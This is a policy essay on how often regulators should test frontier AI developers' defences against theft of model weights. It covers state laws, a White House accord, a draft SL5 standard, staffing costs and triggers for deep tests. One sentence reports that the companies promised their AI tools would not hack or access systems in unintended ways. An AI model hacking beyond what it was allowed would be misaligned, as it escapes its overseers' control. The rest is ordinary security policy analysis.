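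California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. The framework has to describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights against theft and tampering. The law doesn't require anyone to attack the cluster, but it can make a voluntary promise enforceable, because a developer that breaks its own framework may have to pay a penalty. If the imagined developer's framework promised a red-team attack every six months, skipping one could break the law, which gives a cautious developer a reason to promise less.

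New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A regulator can learn from an incident report that defences have failed, but only after someone has noticed the failure.

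Illinois goes further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. An auditor could attack a developer's systems or ask for the results of earlier attacks, but the audits won't necessarily include an attack test every year.

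These state laws face federal opposition. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a process for identifying state AI policies to challenge, and a Justice Department task force created the following month to fight such laws in court. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft, has a section on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers, but it is not law.

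Current federal measures are voluntary. Newsday (2026) reports that an executive order in June created a framework for the government to examine advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. These examinations test the models, not the infrastructure. Outsiders still could not check the framework's details in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish it.

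In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a separate accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they agreed on deadlines, but set none for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

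The accord barely covers attacks on the companies themselves. According to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026), the auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The companies also promised to work to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That promise covers incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but not the theft of a company's model weights by a foreign intelligence service.

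| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it requires or promises | Attack tests of infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Not specified |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Security measures and outside reviews | Yes, but at no fixed interval |
| California SB 53 | Binding | Published framework, including protection of unreleased weights | Only if the developer promises them |
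| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | No fixed interval |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding from January 2027; audits from 2028 | Yearly independent audit | Depends on what the audit covers |
| June executive order | Voluntary | Government examination of models before release | Aimed at models |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Outside auditor; minimum standards for safety controls | Not among the reported commitments |

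### An audit is not an attack

Suppose the imagined developer's policy is to block all outgoing traffic from the weight storage. An auditor reads the policy, checks the settings on 20 machines and finds that all comply. A red team then discovers that a repair tool is exempt from the block and uses it to send out a dummy file. The auditor may have done the job correctly, since the policy existed and the sampled machines followed it, but nobody had asked whether a thief could get around it.

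Audits can find problems that attacks miss. An auditor can check whether staff fixed last year's flaws, whether managers forbade the most dangerous scenarios, and whether the reported tests happened. Under DORA, authorities judge a threat-led test partly from the firm's documents, which record a real attack whose scope the authorities approved beforehand. A regulator could similarly ask an AI developer's auditor to examine evidence from attacks rather than accept a description of the defences.

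The accord doesn't even settle who may do the auditing. Desai, who heads the security assessment firm Schellman, points out that it does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, or choose a scope so narrow that the auditor never sees the main risks. Schellman sells the accredited assessments that Desai recommends, but the gaps are real, and two companies could meet the same commitment with very different audits.

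Desai describes a new scheme that combines a standard security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The scheme tests agents rather than clusters, but it shows that an audit firm can work with test intervals much shorter than a year.

### What does the SL5 standard require?

AI data centres still lack a finished security standard of their own. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, recommends starting from a proven baseline, such as NIST's, and adding AI-specific requirements. The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues takes this approach for SL5, the highest security level on RAND's scale. The draft has no legal force, but its contributors include security staff from frontier AI developers, so it is a good guide to what a future rule might contain.

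The draft has no penetration-testing requirement of its own. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and special hardware. Later versions are to build on US government baselines that include FedRAMP's strictest one, so they would probably require a yearly penetration test. A yearly test designed for ordinary cloud services would be a weak check on defenses against an attacker with 1,000 experts and years to work.

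The draft requires exfiltration tests, which are attempts to get data out of the protected network, but lets each organisation choose how often to run them. It also proposes a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclaves that hold the weights, and that limit could help set the interval. At one megabit a second, copying one terabyte of weights would take about 93 days. A monthly test of whether staff notice a slow leak could therefore reveal a broken alarm before a thief had copied much more than a third of them. The limit itself would need a separate, more frequent check, because without it the theft might take hours.

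For other kinds of reassessment, the draft is more precise:

- Employers must screen staff again every 18 months in the least sensitive jobs and every 13 months in the most sensitive ones. A move to a more sensitive job or a warning sign from monitoring also triggers a new check.
- They must review how sensitive each job is every year, and whenever its duties or access change significantly.
- They must test a sample of AI accelerators before accepting a delivery, and inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards.
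- They must record which version of a detection system screened each piece of outside data, so that they can screen it again when detection improves significantly.

The last requirement is unusual because it accounts for improvements in testing as well as changes to the site. A cluster's owner could do the same with attack agents by recording which model last attacked each system. When a much stronger model was released, the owner would know which clean results were out of date.

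The draft also sets time limits that a physical exercise could test with a mock intruder and a stopwatch. Following US rules for rooms that hold classified material, it gives guards five minutes to respond to an intruder alarm if sensitive material is in the open and 15 minutes if it is locked away. The limits do not cover network alarms, such as the one that reached the guards too late in the technician's theft.

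The draft's biggest weakness as a basis for regulation is that the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that a building meets the requirements. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such private certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Lyman's objection to exercises run by nuclear plants applies even more strongly here, because the draft provides for no outside inspector.

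Time could also be a problem. The group behind the draft wants developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a range of three to six months. A threat-led test under the banks' procedure takes at least twice as long. If a developer activated SL5 because it had just trained a dangerous model, and had not tested the new defences in advance, it would rely on them for much of a year before receiving the full results of such a test.

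## What testing schedule could a regulator of AI developers sustain?

A regulator with about 40 technical staff could probably run a deep exercise at each of six frontier developers every 18 months, make surprise checks in between and review a sample of the developers' own test records. Deep tests every quarter at all of the developers' main sites would take about 240 testers. No government has a programme of either size, and the public bodies that do the most similar work mostly test models rather than computing clusters.

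### Who could do the testing?

The obvious US candidate is CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and a loan brings the total to about $15 million, according to IFP, a US think tank that wants the centre to have more. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs around $350,000 a year in full, so the whole budget would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing.

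IFP estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year to do all the work assigned to it in the government's AI Action Plan, including evaluating models, writing standards and tracking foreign progress. Regular test attacks on developers' clusters would add to that work. The White House has requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, while a bill that a House committee advanced in June would authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a cap on the number of technical experts the centre may hire, which could limit a testing programme even if the centre had enough money.

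Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that the UK's AI Security Institute had almost six times the US centre's funding and more than three times its staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts the budget ratio at eight to one, apparently because it leaves out the loan, so both ratios imply that the institute's budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. The institute says it has over 100 technical staff, according to AI Directory. In October the UK government announced another £120 million for the institute and £70 million for a new centre that will use AI tools to find vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and the wider economy, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That work sounds closer to cluster testing than model evaluation is.

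Neither the US nor the UK body can force a developer to give testers access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) describe the UK institute as relying on developers' goodwill even for access to models in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the White House's new force has no statutory authority either. A voluntary programme could start without a new law, but a developer could leave it after a bad result.

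The people best able to imitate a state attacker work for intelligence and military agencies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA lead quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems. The agencies would exploit undisclosed software flaws, physically break in, deceive staff and use insiders' credentials, and developers would have to fix critical findings quickly. But the agencies' experts have other work, and an agency may not want to use a secret flaw where a developer's monitoring could record it.

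Civilian agencies may lack the tools for this testing. IFP reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends US critical infrastructure, still had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos weeks after the model's release. Any testing body would need early access to the newest models, because a failed attack with an old model is little evidence that a system is secure.

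### How many teams would it take?

The White House accord includes six developers, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. This estimate assumes that a team has ten people, at IFP's figure of $350,000 each, and completes three deep tests a year. Testing each developer once every three years would require two tests a year, which is less than one team's work. If each developer has three critical sites and every site needs its own test, the total rises to six tests a year, which is two teams' work.

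| Interval between deep tests | Teams for one test per developer | Teams for three sites per developer | Testers and yearly staff cost for three sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 0.7 | 2 | 20; $7 million |
| 18 months | 1.3 | 4 | 40; $14 million |
| One year | 2 | 6 | 60; $21 million |
| Three months | 8 | 24 | 240; $84 million |

Yearly tests at every site would cost more than CAISSI's whole budget. Quarterly tests at every site would cost $84 million, which is also what IFP thinks the centre needs for its other duties. Nevo's quarterly exercises look more feasible if they cover one target per developer, which would take eight teams and cost $28 million. The government would still have to find 80 people skilled enough to imitate a state attacker.

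The team's size and pace are guesses. Three tests a year leaves about 17 weeks for each, enough for the 12-week minimum attack phase of a European threat-led (TIBER) test if other staff do most of the planning and reporting. If each team could complete only two tests a year, the same schedule would require 50% more teams.

Extra teams would do little to close the gap with a state attacker. A ten-person team would need ten years to match the 22,000 person-days that a leading state group puts into a standard operation, so the testers would still need a head start.

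Private firms could do much of the testing, as they do for European banks. If supervising each test took one person-year, 18 tests a year would need 18 officials instead of 60 testers on the public payroll. But a specialist firm with only six possible clients has good reason to please them, so the regulator should choose and pay the testers itself and recover the cost through a fee on developers. Transformer describes a draft US bill under which CAISSI would license independent organisations to audit models. Developers would have to use a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations, which would be a poor arrangement for security tests.

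### How much testing can a developer absorb?

If a regulator ran a 12-week attack every quarter, each attack would start about a week after the last one ended, long before the end of the 18 weeks that the TIBER process allows for lessons and reports. Security staff would also come to assume that a test was always under way. An analyst who thinks a 2 a.m. alarm is probably a test may be slower to wake a manager.

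The time needed for repairs also limits how often a regulator can test. The Bank of England counted an average of 36 successful tactics in each of its threat-led tests. Suppose that each one needs a repair, and that the developer can fix ten serious flaws a month beyond those its ordinary tests find. One deep test a year at each of three sites would add nine repairs a month, just within that capacity. Quarterly tests would add 36, so the backlog would grow by 26 a month. The real backlog would grow more slowly, because the same weaknesses would turn up at several sites and some repairs fix many at once. A regulator should still check a developer's backlog before ordering another deep test.

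Short tests would reduce both problems, but the Pentagon's experience suggests they would miss serious weaknesses. They are better suited to narrow questions, such as whether the guards answer the phone.

### Five ways to decide when to test

| Design | Coverage | Cost to the regulator | Independence | Main way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | Every site in turn, whether or not it has changed | Predictable | High if the regulator supplies the attackers | Prepare for the date and relax afterwards |
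| Change-triggered tests | Sites where old results no longer apply | Uneven, with bursts of work | Depends on who declares the change | Split or relabel changes |
| Random short-notice tests | Narrow on each visit, broad over time | Low per visit | High | Delay inspectors at the gate |
| Developer-run exercises that the regulator observes | Broad, since developers know their systems | Low | Low | Choose easy scenarios and friendly attackers |
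| Continuous feed of test evidence | Wide, but mostly networks and known techniques | Low once running | Medium | Leave out awkward tests |

A fixed calendar lets everyone plan ahead, which matters when an exercise needs a second guard force. It also ensures that every site is eventually tested. It works best as a maximum interval between tests, with other methods used to decide whether to test a site sooner.

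**Change-triggered tests.** The NRC is adopting this approach for one inspection. Instead of checking every three years how plants account for their nuclear material, it will check only when a plant meets set criteria, such as certain kinds of fuel handling. NRC staff proposed the change and the Commission approved it. This saves the NRC work because plants rarely meet the criteria. At AI developers, a careless trigger would add work. If every new model required a deep test, and all six developers released one every two months as Anthropic has, the regulator would face 36 tests a year and need 12 teams.

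Suppose each random short-notice test checks one thing, takes four inspectors a week on site, and needs another ten person-days for preparation and reporting. At 30 person-days per test, a ten-person team could do 72 a year, an average of four at each of 18 sites. Doing 72 deep tests a year would take 24 teams. If the regulator chose dates purely by chance, about one site in eight would get no visit in any given six months, so it should also set a maximum gap between visits. Surprise tests can cover alarms, access rules and badge controls, but not a mock armed assault, which guards must know about in advance.

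Developer-run exercises save a regulator time. NRC staff estimated that approving a plant's own scenarios takes 32 inspector hours, while writing them takes 96. According to Safford, the Commission also wants to send fewer inspectors to the exercises it observes, use more technology to watch them, and sample what guards, attackers and controllers do. Lighter oversight makes sense for a site whose defences inspectors already know, but at a new AI cluster, nobody outside the company would know which scenarios the developer had avoided. The regulator could reduce this problem by naming the target, bringing an outside attack team, and picking one of several prepared scenarios at random on the day.

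With a continuous feed of evidence, the developer would record every automated attack and its result, and the regulator would rerun a random sample. Suppose a developer submits 10,000 records a month and 2 percent are false. A random sample of 150 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one false record. Even if each rerun cost $168, the median for an AI attack on the UK institute's hardest test network, checking 150 a month would cost about $25,000.

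Sampling can only check the records the developer submits. If the developer never tests a repair tool that bypasses its firewall, no sample will reveal the gap. The regulator would need to add some attacks of its own, plant harmless weaknesses and require logs in which deletions leave a visible trace. Inspectors would also have to replay sampled tests quickly, or against a saved copy of the settings, because a correct result may be out of date within days. The detailed records could stay on the developer's premises, where inspectors would run the replays, to avoid creating another collection of secrets worth stealing.

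### Which changes should trigger a deep test?

The definitions below are more precise than "significant change" and rely on records a regulator could check, though the thresholds are judgements that might change with experience.

| Change | Definition | Records to check | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New site | A building will hold usable weights for the first time, or a site's power capacity has grown by half since its last exercise | Leases and power contracts | Physical exercise, before weights arrive at a new building |
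| New network design | A new connection to the weight storage, a new family of accelerators, or new software for keeping jobs apart | Signed configuration records | Red-team test of the new part within 30 days |
| New class of model | Training will use at least four times the computing of the last model covered by a deep exercise, or the model reaches a higher danger level in the developer's own framework | Computing bills and evaluation results | Deep exercise before training ends |
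| Large staff change | Half the people with access to the weights have joined since the last test, or a new company guards the site | Payroll, access lists and guard contracts | Deceptive-email and insider tests, or a guard drill |

A slightly lower threshold would trigger tests much sooner. If the number of people with access to the weights grew as fast as Anthropic's headcount, half of them would be new after seven or eight months, and a third after about four and a half. Reaching either threshold is not a good reason for a full exercise, so the table assigns staff changes a cheaper test. Likewise, when a developer switches its AI agents to a new model, an automated check of what the agents can reach would be more proportionate than a mock theft.

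Developers could avoid these triggers in several ways. A developer that expanded a site by 40 percent twice could claim that neither expansion reached the threshold, so the regulator should add up all changes since the last test. Developers could also keep new workers off the payroll by calling them contractors, so the count should cover everyone with access. Finally, a developer might keep a powerful model for internal use and argue that it had released nothing. The definition therefore refers to training, which is when the weights first become worth stealing.

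Relabelling is harder to prevent. A network redesign can look like a series of routine repairs, and the developer's engineers can tell the difference better than an inspector can. Comparing the current configuration with the one testers last attacked would help, because the comparison doesn't depend on how the developer labelled the changes. Leases, power contracts and stock-market filings are an outside check on larger changes, since a developer has other reasons to keep these records accurate.

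Triggers can also discourage good changes. An engineer who wants to add a barrier around the weight storage may postpone the work if it would require a month of testing. Changes that only remove access should therefore need no more than an automated check that nothing else broke.

None of these triggers takes effect when attackers improve, so the regulator would have to declare that change itself, for example after the December result on the UK institute's hardest network.

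### A layered schedule

Combining the designs lets each cover what the others miss. The illustrative schedule below assumes six developers with three critical sites each.

| Layer | How often | Who does it | Basis for the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Daily, and after each change | The developer; the regulator samples the records | Low computing costs are evidence for frequent tests; daily rather than weekly is a judgement |
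| Standing red team | All year | The developer's staff, with an outside team from time to time | Pentagon experience favours year-round work, though without a controlled comparison |
| Spot checks | Four a year per site on average, at random, never more than six months apart | The regulator | Nursing-home data support unpredictable dates; the number is a judgement |
| Deep exercise | Every 12 to 18 months per developer, or on a trigger | Outside or government testers whom the regulator chooses | The length of bank tests limits the pace; no data show that this interval is best |
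| Review of the assumed attacker | Yearly, and after a large advance in attack tools | The regulator, with intelligence agencies | Rapid gains in AI cyber ability rule out a much longer gap; a year is a judgement |

Each deep exercise would test the routes to the weights across the whole company, but the physical part would cover only one site. If the sites took turns, each would have a physical exercise every three to four and a half years unless a trigger brought it forward. That may be acceptable for a finished building with a stable guard force, and the spot checks would show whether the guards were still competent. A growing campus would set off the trigger for new sites much sooner.

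If each of six developers had a deep exercise every 18 months, the regulator would run four a year. Two more in response to triggers would bring the total to six, enough work for two teams of ten. Spot checks would occupy another ten people. Six more, one per developer, would sample test records, and four would handle triggers and the review of attackers. That makes 40 technical staff. With one support employee for every six to ten technical staff, the ratio IFP allows, staff would cost about $16 million a year. Shortening the interval to 12 months would add about seven testers. The regulator wouldn't need all these staff at once. Under the phased programme that Banerjee and Aarne propose, less than one full team could handle the one or two developers that volunteer in the first year.

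The law would also have to give the regulator a right of entry, access to records, and the power to set repair deadlines. Without these powers, the regulator could hire all 40 people and still have to wait for a developer's permission to test.

### Objections

Sixteen million dollars is more than the US now spends on CAISI, and some would rather use any new money for evaluating models. But the sum is small for the industry. Anthropic pays that much in less than ten hours to rent its capacity at the two Colossus clusters. Developers' own costs would be higher, since they would have to run the daily tests, employ the red team and repair what it found. A careful developer should do most of that work anyway, so regulation would mainly add the staff time for exercises and any training time lost to them.

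Test results are harder to keep anonymous with six companies than with dozens of nuclear plants. If a regulator ran four exercises in a year and reported one failure, rivals and journalists could probably work out who had failed, and an attacker would know which company to target. Even an anonymous lesson about a particular accelerator might identify the company using it. The regulator could give the details to a few legislators or auditors with security clearance and, after urgent repairs were finished, publish totals covering two or three years, though the public might want more information sooner.

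The risk of capture is already visible. ABC News reports that CAISI has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and has been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House, The Information reports* (2026) relayed a report of plans to move three of its senior officials there. Supporters say closer ties could bring the centre more prominence and money, but such ties could also make it awkward for the centre to report that a politically favoured company had failed a test. Daws adds that the administration may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

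Regulatory capture can also happen through technical details. The nuclear industry is drafting a scoring method that would limit how many of the official attacker's abilities a single exercise may combine. NRC staff support it, partly because the Department of Energy uses a similar method and very complex scenarios can be unrealistic. But the companies being tested would help decide how hard the test may be. An AI regulator should write its own scoring rules, rotate its testers and let an independent auditor compare the scenarios it used with those it rejected.

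A completed exercise may also give false assurance, especially if the developer advertises it. Each result should therefore include the type of attacker the testers imitated, the routes they tried, the help they had and the changes that would invalidate it. A bank or government customer could then see, for example, that a test in March covered a network the developer replaced in June. The regulator could also forbid developers from advertising a result without these details.

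Finally, an exercise every 18 months may be too slow for a cluster that changes every day. The exposure model supports this concern if the exercise is the only deep test. If, as before, a shallow weakness appears every eight months and a deep one every two years, daily software tests and a perfect exercise every 18 months would leave the cluster exposed about 30 percent of the time. That figure would fall to about 6 percent if the standing red team found as much as a perfect deep test every three months would. Most of the protection would therefore come from the developer's red team, while the exercise would show whether that team was effective and whether people responded in time.

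Those figures cover only undiscovered weaknesses. If each repair then took a month, the cluster would have at least one open weakness, known or unknown, about 21 percent of the time. Two-week repairs would reduce that to 13 percent. A regulator worried about speed should enforce repair deadlines before it pays for more exercises.
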